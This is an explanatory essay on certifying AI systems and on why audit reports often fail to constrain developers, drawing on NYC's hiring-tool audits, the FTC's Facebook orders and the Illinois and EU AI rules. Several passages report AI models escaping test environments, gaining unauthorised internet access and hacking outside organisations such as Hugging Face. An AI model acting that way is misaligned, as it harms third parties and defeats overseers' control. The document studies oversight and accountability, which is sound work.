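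METR's review of the 2025 pilot report quotes Anthropic's explanation that "very low" means the models "do not pose a significant risk" of actions that contribute significantly to a catastrophe. This replaces one vague term with another. One reader might take "very low" to mean one chance in a thousand a year, and another might take it to mean one in a million. For a catastrophe that would kill a million people, the first reading implies an average of 1,000 deaths a year and the second, one.

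Other fields publish definitions of the probability terms they use. In the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, for example, "very unlikely" means a probability of at most 10 per cent. AI developers could publish their own definitions, but they could not simply adopt the panel's, because a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe would be appalling.

Nobody has measured how often AI models cause catastrophes, so a figure such as "one in 40,000" would suggest more precision than the evidence supports. A wide range would be more honest, such as "between one in 10,000 and one in a million a year, in the judgement of our staff". If the staff cannot agree even on a range that wide, the report should tell the regulator.

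A verbal rating can also stay the same while the risk changes. In April 2026, Anthropic (2026) rated the risk from misaligned behaviour "very low, but higher than for previous models". A reader who saw only "very low" would have missed the increase.

Then, in August, the rating went up to "low". *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (Axios, 2026) reported this as a higher estimate of the risk, following recent cybersecurity incidents. But according to The Next Web, Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported "very low" and raised the rating because it was less certain. September's system card gives the same reason. A regulator may want stronger safeguards if the danger has grown, but may first want more investigation if the company has become less sure of its assessment. A certifier can avoid this confusion by reporting the risk estimate and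 the confidence in it separately.

It can also ask what evidence would change the rating. In its review of the Opus 4.6 report, METR noted that Anthropic had never said, even roughly, how much misaligned behaviour would be compatible with dangerous goals. Without such a limit, a reader can't tell whether the misaligned behaviour Anthropic found was close to a serious problem.

METR's layout in that review is a good model. For each claim, METR separately rated the reasoning, the information provided and its own agreement. It had significant issues with the reasoning on three of the eight routes to catastrophe, and only "mostly" agreed that these three contributed little risk. The separate ratings let a reader see where METR accepted a claim despite problems with the argument for it, which a single pass mark would have hidden.

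### The expectation gap

Accountants use the term "expectation gap" for the difference between what auditors assert and what readers assume. Brenda Porter, who studied company audits in the early 1990s, divided this gap into parts with different causes. All of them can occur in AI certification.

Some readers expect the impossible, such as a guarantee that the insurer's agent will never wrongly deny a claim, and a clear report can correct them. Others expect something that auditors could do but that no rule requires. Someone who learns that a developer has passed its Illinois audit may reasonably assume that the auditor checked whether the developer reported its incidents on time. The law does not require that check, so lawmakers would have to close this part of the gap. Readers may also expect work that the auditor should have done but did badly. For example, TÜV's auditors failed to act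 on PIP's missing purchases of gel, and better wording in a report would not have helped the patients.

Summaries can make an audit appear broader than it is, as two law firms' accounts of the Illinois Act show. Under the Act, the auditor must describe whether the developer has "substantially complied" with "this Section", meaning section 10. But Levi and colleagues, who are lawyers, told their clients that the auditor must describe whether the developer has substantially complied with "the Act". Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) makes the same change, so in both summaries the audit appears to cover incident reporting as well. If law firms omit that limit when summarizing a statute, journalists summarizing a 200-page audit probably will too.

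### How limits disappear in summaries

People quote a report's conclusions without stating the scope, so the certifier should put both in the same sentence. For example, it could write, "The developer substantially complied with section 10 in 2028; we did not examine its incident reporting." That sentence is harder to shorten misleadingly than a conclusion on page 1 with the exclusions on page 90.

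The exclusions can be large. Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 leaves out threats in which people's intentional harmful actions play a central role. This is sensible for a report on what the model might do by itself, but a headline of "risk very low" would seem to cover criminal use of the model too.

Sometimes the original wording is too broad. Three days after the date on its April risk update, Anthropic corrected the update to say that testers had attacked one key component of its monitoring system, not the whole system. It also narrowed a passage about future alignment risks to cover only those resembling failures already seen in Mythos Preview. Both corrections appear in a public list of changes, which is good practice, but anyone who had already quoted the first version could miss them. A certifier could reduce this problem by checking every broad term in its summary, such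 as "the system" or "all risks", against what the testers examined.

Redactions disappear even more completely in a summary, which has no black bars to show where the full report was redacted. Illinois has developers publish their own summary of the audit and does not require them to list what they left out. An auditor who wants the summary to be accurate should include a one-page version in the signed report, so that readers can compare it with the developer's.

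Anthropic gave an instance of Claude Mythos 5 access to internal documents and asked it whether the draft of the company's August report misrepresented or omitted anything. As The Next Web recounts, Claude objected that Anthropic had fully redacted an incident that was among the most informative about its models' alignment, and argued that the company could have described it in abstract terms. Anthropic published this criticism but not the description. Readers therefore know that something important is missing, which they would not have learned if the report had left out the incident without mentioning it. The certifier should likewise state in its summary how many redactions there are and whether any of them affects a conclusion.

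### Power's objection that audits become rituals

A well-organised report can still rest on an examination that checked little of substance. In *The Audit Society* (1997), a study of the spread of auditing in Britain, the accounting scholar Michael Power argues that auditors often check an organisation's system of controls instead of the work itself, and that organisations respond by producing whatever is easy to audit. Auditing can then become a "ritual of verification" that reassures people without telling them much. When such audits fail, people usually demand more of them and rarely ask whether auditing works.

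A fixed table of operational facts could encourage this. A developer that knows the seven rows in advance can assign someone to fill each one, and a tired official may mistake a full table for a good result.

The Gujarat trial gives the best reply. The ordinary audits there were close to the empty ritual Power describes, but false reports fell sharply once plants stopped choosing and paying their auditors and other people repeated the auditors' measurements. So auditing need not be empty, but improving it took more than a new form.

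A certifier can apply this lesson by asking how someone else could show that each sentence in its report was wrong. A second team can repeat the test behind "the filter blocked 190 of 200 requests on 4 March", but would have much more trouble refuting "controls are appropriately designed". A report made mostly of sentences like the second deserves Power's suspicion.

### What good wording cannot do

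Better wording can't make up for missing evidence. To halve the upper bound on the insurer's rate of wrongful denials, the certifier must check about 6,000 claims without finding a wrongful denial, instead of 3,000. Good writing can even do harm if it makes a weak examination more convincing than a thorough but badly described one. The certifier can limit this danger by stating the number of cases and the level of access beside each conclusion.

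A report also cannot include a risk that nobody looked for. The Next Web reports that between May 2025 and April 2026, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run on the platforms contractors use to rate its models' answers. About 50,000 people had access through these platforms and generated around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had switched off the filters and the logs that would have recorded flagged requests.

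Anthropic published its February risk report during this period. It has since acknowledged that the report did not consider these platforms, and it now judges that the risk at the time was low rather than very low. A later search flagged 1,197 conversations, most of them from Anthropic's own staff or deliberate tests. Employees read the other 62 and a sample of the tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic thinks the gap is very unlikely to have increased real-world risk, but it now considers it more likely that other problems of this kind exist.

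February's report might have made the gap slightly easier to find if it had listed what the company had examined. If the list had named the public app, the programming interface and employees' tools, a contractor who read it might have asked about the platform they used every day. Clearer writing alone would not have helped, and neither would a list of exclusions, because nobody had thought of the platforms.

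Mowshowitz makes a related criticism of Anthropic's eight routes to catastrophe, arguing that ruling out a list of dangers is convincing only if the company did not prepare its defences with that list in mind. A certifier could therefore write its own list before reading the developer's. Suppose the certifier lists ten dangers. If the developer has already dealt with all ten, the reader has some reason to think the developer's list is reasonably complete. If it has missed three, it has probably missed others that neither of them thought of.

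Finally, a clear report does not give its reader any power. Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford stress this in *Seeing without knowing* (2018), which sets out ten limits of using transparency to hold algorithms accountable. People may see how a system works without understanding it, and a company can hide an important fact among thousands of trivial ones. If those responsible face no consequences, disclosure may only make the public cynical. Ananny and Crawford recommend examining the whole arrangement of people, institutions and software, not just the algorithm. By that standard, the table's row on who can stop the system may be more useful than its row on the version number.

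People with power still need to know what to use it on. US regulators had the power to refuse approval to Volkswagen's diesel cars all along, but they used it only after researchers had published measurements of the cars' emissions on the road.

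## Why a sound report may leave a developer unconstrained

Suppose a certifier finds that the insurer's agent wrongly denies 3 in 100 valid flood claims, and sends a clear report to the state insurance regulator. If the insurer would rather leave the agent alone, the report will probably change nothing unless all of these conditions hold:

1. An official reads it closely enough to notice the flood claims.
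2. The law allows that official to act on the finding.
3. A rule or policy sets the error rate at which the official should act.
4. The official can impose a cost that matters to the insurer.
5. The official, and anyone who can overrule her, is willing to impose it.

A large customer, a judge or the insurer's own directors could take the official's place, but they would need much the same things.

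A cost matters if it changes the insurer's calculation. Let *c* be the cost of repairing the agent, *F* the penalty for leaving it alone and *q* the chance of having to pay that penalty. An insurer that cared only about money would repair the agent if

*qF* > *c*.

If the repair costs $2 million and the maximum fine is $50,000, the insurer saves money by paying the fine, even if it is certain to be caught.

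A finding may be unlikely to lead to change even when each of the five conditions is fairly likely to hold. If each had an 80 per cent chance, independently of the others, the finding would lead to a change in only about a third of cases (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). In practice the conditions affect each other, since an official who can impose only a trivial fine has little reason to study a 200-page report. Honest audits reduced pollution in Gujarat partly because the regulator was already willing to cut off a factory's water or electricity.

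### New York City's audits of hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, was the first law to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains that employers must hire an independent auditor every year, post a summary of the results on their websites and tell applicants that they use the software.

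For each sex and racial or ethnic group, the auditor calculates an impact ratio:

impact ratio = group's selection rate / selection rate of the most-selected group.

If a tool selects 30 per cent of men and 21 per cent of women, the ratio for women is 0.7. Under a rule of thumb in US employment law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination. Local Law 144 requires employers to publish the ratio but sets no minimum. An employer whose tool scored 0.4 could comply with it by publishing that figure and keep using the tool, though doing so might still break other discrimination laws.

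For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched for the audits as job seekers would. They checked 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to applicants from 13.

The other employers may not have broken the law, because it covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Each employer decides for itself whether it meets any of these conditions. Two companies could use identical software to rank applicants, and only one might need an audit. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

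An employer with no audit on its website might not use such a tool, might never have heard of the law, might still be looking for an auditor, or might have hidden the report somewhere the students didn't look. It might also have paid for an audit and decided not to publish it. The researchers call this "null compliance", meaning that an outsider cannot tell a violation from an exemption.

The audits that employers did post were nearly all favourable, with only 9 of their 386 impact ratios below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many, perhaps most, tools on the market fall below that level. Several had clients who paid for an audit of a tool the law covered and then declined to post the audit. One employer took down a report with ratios below 0.8 in two demographic areas, although it may have stopped using the tool.

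Employers with bad results had a reason to hide them, and a lawyer could easily have recommended silence. The penalty is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation, while a published report of bias could help rejected applicants win a much larger discrimination case.

The study's sample came mainly from employers that hire Cornell University students, and the students searched only a few months after the law came into effect. They did not submit applications, so they would have missed notices that employers sent by email. But public reports were still scarce a year later. Gerchick (2025) collected every audit known to be public in early November 2024 and found 44 reports covering 116 audits.

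The city agency responsible for the law mostly waited for complaints. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the agency's enforcement "ineffective". According to DLA Piper, the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools, and 75 per cent of them never reached the agency. The agency reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible problems in the same audits. The agency had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

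The Comptroller's announcement, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted, adds that the agency had particular trouble identifying violations when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit. The researchers could not interpret these employers' silence either. The agency has agreed to carry out most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including interviews with employers and demonstrations of their tools where appropriate. This should help it find violations, but Local Law 144 will still not prohibit employers from using a tool with a low impact ratio.

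### Facebook's favourable privacy assessments

In New York, many findings never reached the public. In Facebook's case, the regulator received regular reports from an outside assessor, but the reports gave it no reason for alarm.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, accused Facebook in 2011 of deceiving users about who could see their information. Facebook settled, and the resulting order, which became final in 2012, required it to run a privacy programme and have an independent professional assess the programme every two years for 20 years. Facebook chose the accounting firm PwC as the assessor, subject to the FTC's approval. Facebook had to send the FTC the first assessment, but later ones only on request.

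In 2014, a personality-quiz app collected Facebook data on the few hundred thousand people who installed it and on their friends. Facebook later estimated that up to 87 million people may have been affected. The app's developer passed data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. Facebook learned of this from a newspaper report in December 2015 and asked those involved to delete the data, but did not tell the affected users at the time.

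PwC's assessment for February 2015 to February 2017 concluded that Facebook's privacy controls were working well enough to provide reasonable assurance. The redacted version that became public did not mention Cambridge Analytica, so outsiders could not tell whether Facebook had told PwC about it. PwC had also reached a favourable conclusion for the previous two years, when the app was collecting the data that Cambridge Analytica obtained.

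PwC assessed the controls that Facebook's management had described, much as an accountant does in a SOC 2 examination. Its conclusion may have been defensible by that standard. If a company's list of controls includes a review of new apps but no check on what developers do with data they have already collected, an assessor can confirm that every listed control works and still miss what happened to 87 million people's data. The FTC did not publicly confirm its investigation until March 2018, after newspapers had revealed the scale of the collection.

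The FTC's new order, announced in July 2019, included a penalty of $5 billion, about 9 per cent of Facebook's revenue in the previous year. Under the order, the assessor must now rely mainly on its own fact-gathering, sampling and testing instead of management's assertions. Facebook may not mislead the assessor, and the FTC can both approve and remove the assessor. Every quarter, the assessor reports to an independent privacy committee of the board, and Facebook's chief executive must certify that the company is complying. He can personally face civil or criminal penalties for a false certification.

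These changes made the findings more useful to the FTC. In May 2023, the FTC proposed further restrictions on the company, by then called Meta, including a ban on profiting from data about users under 18. It cited gaps and weaknesses that the new assessor had identified. Meta challenged the proposal in court. Even with a critical report and an existing order, the FTC could not immediately impose the remedy it wanted.

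### The warnings inside OpenAI

OpenAI's executives already had the authority to act when two employees emailed them in 2026 to warn them about the company's tests. Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), which carries part of a New York Times report, describes the employees' concern that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing, either to gauge their capabilities or to secure them. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. According to the employees, the company added no security measures.

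OpenAI's models later broke out of their test environments and attacked Hugging Face and other organisations. Closer monitoring might not have prevented this. But 凤凰网's *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视，模型突破测试环境攻击Hugging Face等机构* (2026), a Chinese account of the same New York Times report, adds that a later OpenAI review found other cases of unauthorised internet access that nobody had noticed at the time. The employees had warned about this kind of failure.

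OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told the newspaper that the company takes every security report and concern seriously and has internal channels for raising them. He said OpenAI was improving its practices as its models became more capable, but recognised it needed to move faster. It had slowed some development and was strengthening the security of its research and testing.

AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report, says that staff had raised security concerns with OpenAI's leaders and board over several years. Some of them came to believe that management cared more about keeping pace with competitors than about security. In August, after the Hugging Face attack, a senior executive moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to work on security infrastructure. OpenAI told Reuters that it invests heavily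 in security and that its recent actions show the programme is working.

These warnings came from employees, but a certifier's report would have reached the same executives, who would have had the same release date to meet. Outside researchers also had some trouble getting a response. 凤凰网 describes how the non-profit Objective-See Foundation reported a flaw that could expose a ChatGPT user's private conversations if an attacker had already broken into the user's device. The report sat in OpenAI's official system until one of the researchers contacted friends at the company and its head of information security. They responded promptly, and OpenAI fixed the flaw. A certifier shouldn't have to depend on personal contacts to get a response, so its contract could name the executive who must answer each serious finding and set a deadline.

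Employees may also hesitate to help a certifier if they fear losing their jobs. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that three people dismissed in the autumn said OpenAI had punished them for being outspoken about safety or working with outside researchers. OpenAI denies this and says it dismissed them for mishandling sensitive information. The dismissals may make other employees more cautious about what they tell outsiders, whichever account is right.

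The Illinois Act will help a little. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that large developers must offer an anonymous way to report dangers and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation. An employee who warned about poor monitoring would know whether anyone was looking into it. But executives could still investigate the warning and keep the release date.

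### The levers that exist now

The existing rules differ greatly in who can act on a finding and how much they can make a company pay.

| Lever | Who can act | Largest direct sanction | Where the chain may break |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Illinois Act** | State attorney general, through the courts | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | The penalty is small, and officials may see only a redacted report |
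| **White House accord** | The companies themselves | None | Nobody outside can enforce it |
| **EU AI Act, general-purpose models** | European Commission | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; limits on sale or withdrawal of the model | The Act may not cover tests before release |
| **EU Digital Services Act, large platforms** | European Commission | 6 per cent of worldwide turnover | A platform may reject an auditor's recommendations if it explains why |

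Illinois's penalties are tiny for the largest developers. Basu reports that OpenAI was seeking funds in September at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. The maximum penalty for a repeat violation is about 0.0002 per cent of that, like a $2 fine for someone with $1 million. New York's law on frontier developers has the same maximum penalties, while the maximum under California's is $1 million.

Suppose a developer with a yearly revenue of $50 billion would lose $200 million by delaying a release for a month to finish the tests it has promised. If the developer considered only the fine, it would release the model without the delay even if Illinois were certain to impose its maximum of $3 million. Under the EU's AI Act, the maximum fine for such a company would be $1.5 billion, so the delay would be worthwhile if the chance of paying that fine were above about 13 per cent. This assumes that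 skipping the tests also broke EU law and that the Commission would impose the maximum, which regulators seldom do.

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, and it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the source code if necessary. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model's sale or withdraw the model. An outside certifier's report could therefore lead to a second examination by experts whom the developer neither chose nor paid.

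The Commission may soon test these powers. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month because their agents had hacked outside systems during tests. But the Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, and The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think this exemption covers such tests. If they are right, the Commission would have no authority over the tests, even with a large enough penalty and the will to act.

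The EU has more experience with compulsory audits under its Digital Services Act, which requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor gives an opinion that is positive, positive with comments or negative. Unless the opinion is simply positive, the company has one month to write an implementation report saying how it will carry out each recommendation or why it won't. It must later publish this report along with the audit.

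Such a rule would make sense for AI developers. Auditors in Illinois will also make recommendations, but Latham & Watkins list no duty for the developer to respond to them. If an auditor recommended that the officer responsible for stopping releases see test results before the launch date is announced, the developer could publish the recommendation and never respond to it. Under the European rule, a developer that didn't follow the recommendation would have to explain why, and the next year's auditor could check the explanation.

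The platforms published their first audits in late 2024. In December 2025, the Commission imposed its first fine under the Digital Services Act, ordering X to pay €120 million over misleading blue check marks, an inadequate advertising archive and barriers to researchers. The Commission had opened that case in December 2023 and announced its preliminary findings in July 2024, both before the first audits appeared, so the fine is not evidence that an audit led to punishment. The audits' clearer effect so far is that companies have had to answer their auditors in public.

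The White House accord has no penalties, but breaking a public promise may still have legal consequences. The FTC's original case against Facebook was based on differences between what the company told users and what it did. The agency could try the same argument against a developer that announced outside audits and then prevented the auditor from working. That argument would be much harder to make against a developer that had promised only controls "operating as intended".

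The US government also influences developers without a statute. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 because of security concerns, with access approved customer by customer. A request like this can affect a release much faster than a lawsuit. But outsiders do not know what finding would prompt the next request, and an administration could be easier on companies it likes.

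### Pressure that needs no regulator

A developer may respond to a bad finding even if no official can punish it. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had been preparing to release. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). It had become more persistent at completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against the model's unauthorised behaviour.

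This is good evidence that a finding can stop a release without a regulator. OpenAI had test results, a standard to compare them with and executives willing to accept a delay. It was also under unusual pressure. Its models had attacked other companies during the summer, it had just paused training of its most advanced models, and AI executives were due to meet the president the next day. OpenAI had put its release schedule first when the two employees raised concerns. A developer with no public incident may find it easier to decide that a model is good enough.

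OpenAI also set the standard itself and can change it. In November it released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, and an outside certifier could check whether that model met the same standard that GPT-6.1 failed. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that month, describes contained research environments and close monitoring of models used inside the company. A certifier could also check whether both were in use during the tests of GPT-6.2.

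Customers can also put pressure on a developer. The housing office could require in its contract that if the certifier suspends the assistant's certificate, the assistant must, within a day, stop answering questions about eviction. The contract would then set the threshold and penalty that a statute lacks. This works well against a contractor that depends on the city's business. It would have much less effect on a frontier developer with hundreds of millions of users, unless many large customers demanded the same terms.

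Insurers can act before anyone suffers harm. If an insurer charged the contractor $100,000 more a year while the look-up tool remained faulty, a $60,000 repair would pay for itself within eight months. But insurers respond to losses they expect to pay for, so a bad finding about a developer's model would not raise its premium if its policy excluded AI-related harms.

Courts can impose larger costs, and a report can help injured people show that the company knew about a danger. The Illinois Act gives them no right to sue, but they may still have claims under other laws. Lawsuits are slow, though. French courts were still deciding what TÜV Rheinland owed to women with PIP implants 13 years after inspectors discovered the fraud.

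Investors may constrain developers more as developers prepare to sell shares to the public. Basu reports that Anthropic warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in its leaked prospectus, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would delay its own share sale until it could "make confident safety decisions". US law penalises companies that mislead investors about important facts, so a developer that had received a damning audit would risk penalties if it described its safeguards as sound in a prospectus. Yet Anthropic's prospectus also sets out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion, and investors care about risks to the company, which can be much smaller than the risks to everyone else.

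Publicity can work within days, as it did when Anthropic apologised for Claude Fable 5's hidden safeguard, but it depends on journalists noticing the finding and the public caring about it. A model that hacks other companies will attract more attention than an auditor's request for a missing log, even if the log would have revealed the next hack. As New York's employers show, a company can also avoid bad publicity by withholding the report, so publicity is most useful when the law requires publication.

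These pressures work best alongside a regulator. Volkswagen admitted its deception only when it faced both bad publicity and regulators' refusal to approve its new cars.

### Do certificates shield companies?

Critics of certification argue that it can be worse than useless, because a company can use its certificate to deflect questions. A minister may see no need for new rules if the companies all have auditors, and a judge may take a favourable report as evidence that the company was careful. The Center for Democracy & Technology similarly warns that a bad assessment regime could protect AI companies more than people. Proposals to give certified companies legal immunity would make that protection explicit.

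Facebook's case supports the critics. For years the FTC could point to outside assessments of Facebook, and these were favourable while an app developer passed on millions of people's data. No one can know whether the FTC would have investigated earlier without them, but a regulator with few staff will spend less time on a company that has just received a favourable report.

The usual defence of reports that don't constrain a developer is that having no record is worse. The Comptroller's staff could find 17 possible problems in New York only because 32 companies had posted their audits, and they could not check the audits of employers that posted nothing. PwC's favourable reports on Facebook gave the FTC and the public something specific to criticise. The 2019 order corrected one of the reports' main weaknesses by requiring the assessor to do its own testing. If Facebook had had no assessor,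 it would have been harder to see that this testing was missing.

This reply is a convincing argument for making companies collect evidence, keep it and let others examine it. It does not justify immunity, because the record is most valuable when an injured person can use it in court. Suppose the certifier warned an insurer in March that the insurer's AI agent was wrongly denying flood claims, and the insurer did nothing. A family that lost its home in June could use the report to show that the insurer knew about the problem. If the law gave every certified insurer immunity, the family's lawsuit would fail despite that evidence.

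Limited protection from penalties is easier to justify. *Null Compliance* points out that employers who publish an audit may expose themselves to discrimination claims, and that no federal body has offered them protection. Some would probably publish more if the legal risk were lower. A legislature could give a company a short period, perhaps three months, in which publishing a bad result would not increase its penalties, provided it fixed the fault. Anyone the fault had already harmed would keep their right to compensation.

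Any such protection should cover only the risks that the certifier examined, and a company should lose it if it withheld relevant evidence. For example, an insurer with a certificate for flood claims could not rely on it in a case about medical claims. The insurer would also lose its protection for flood claims if it had kept the worst month's complaints from the certifier.
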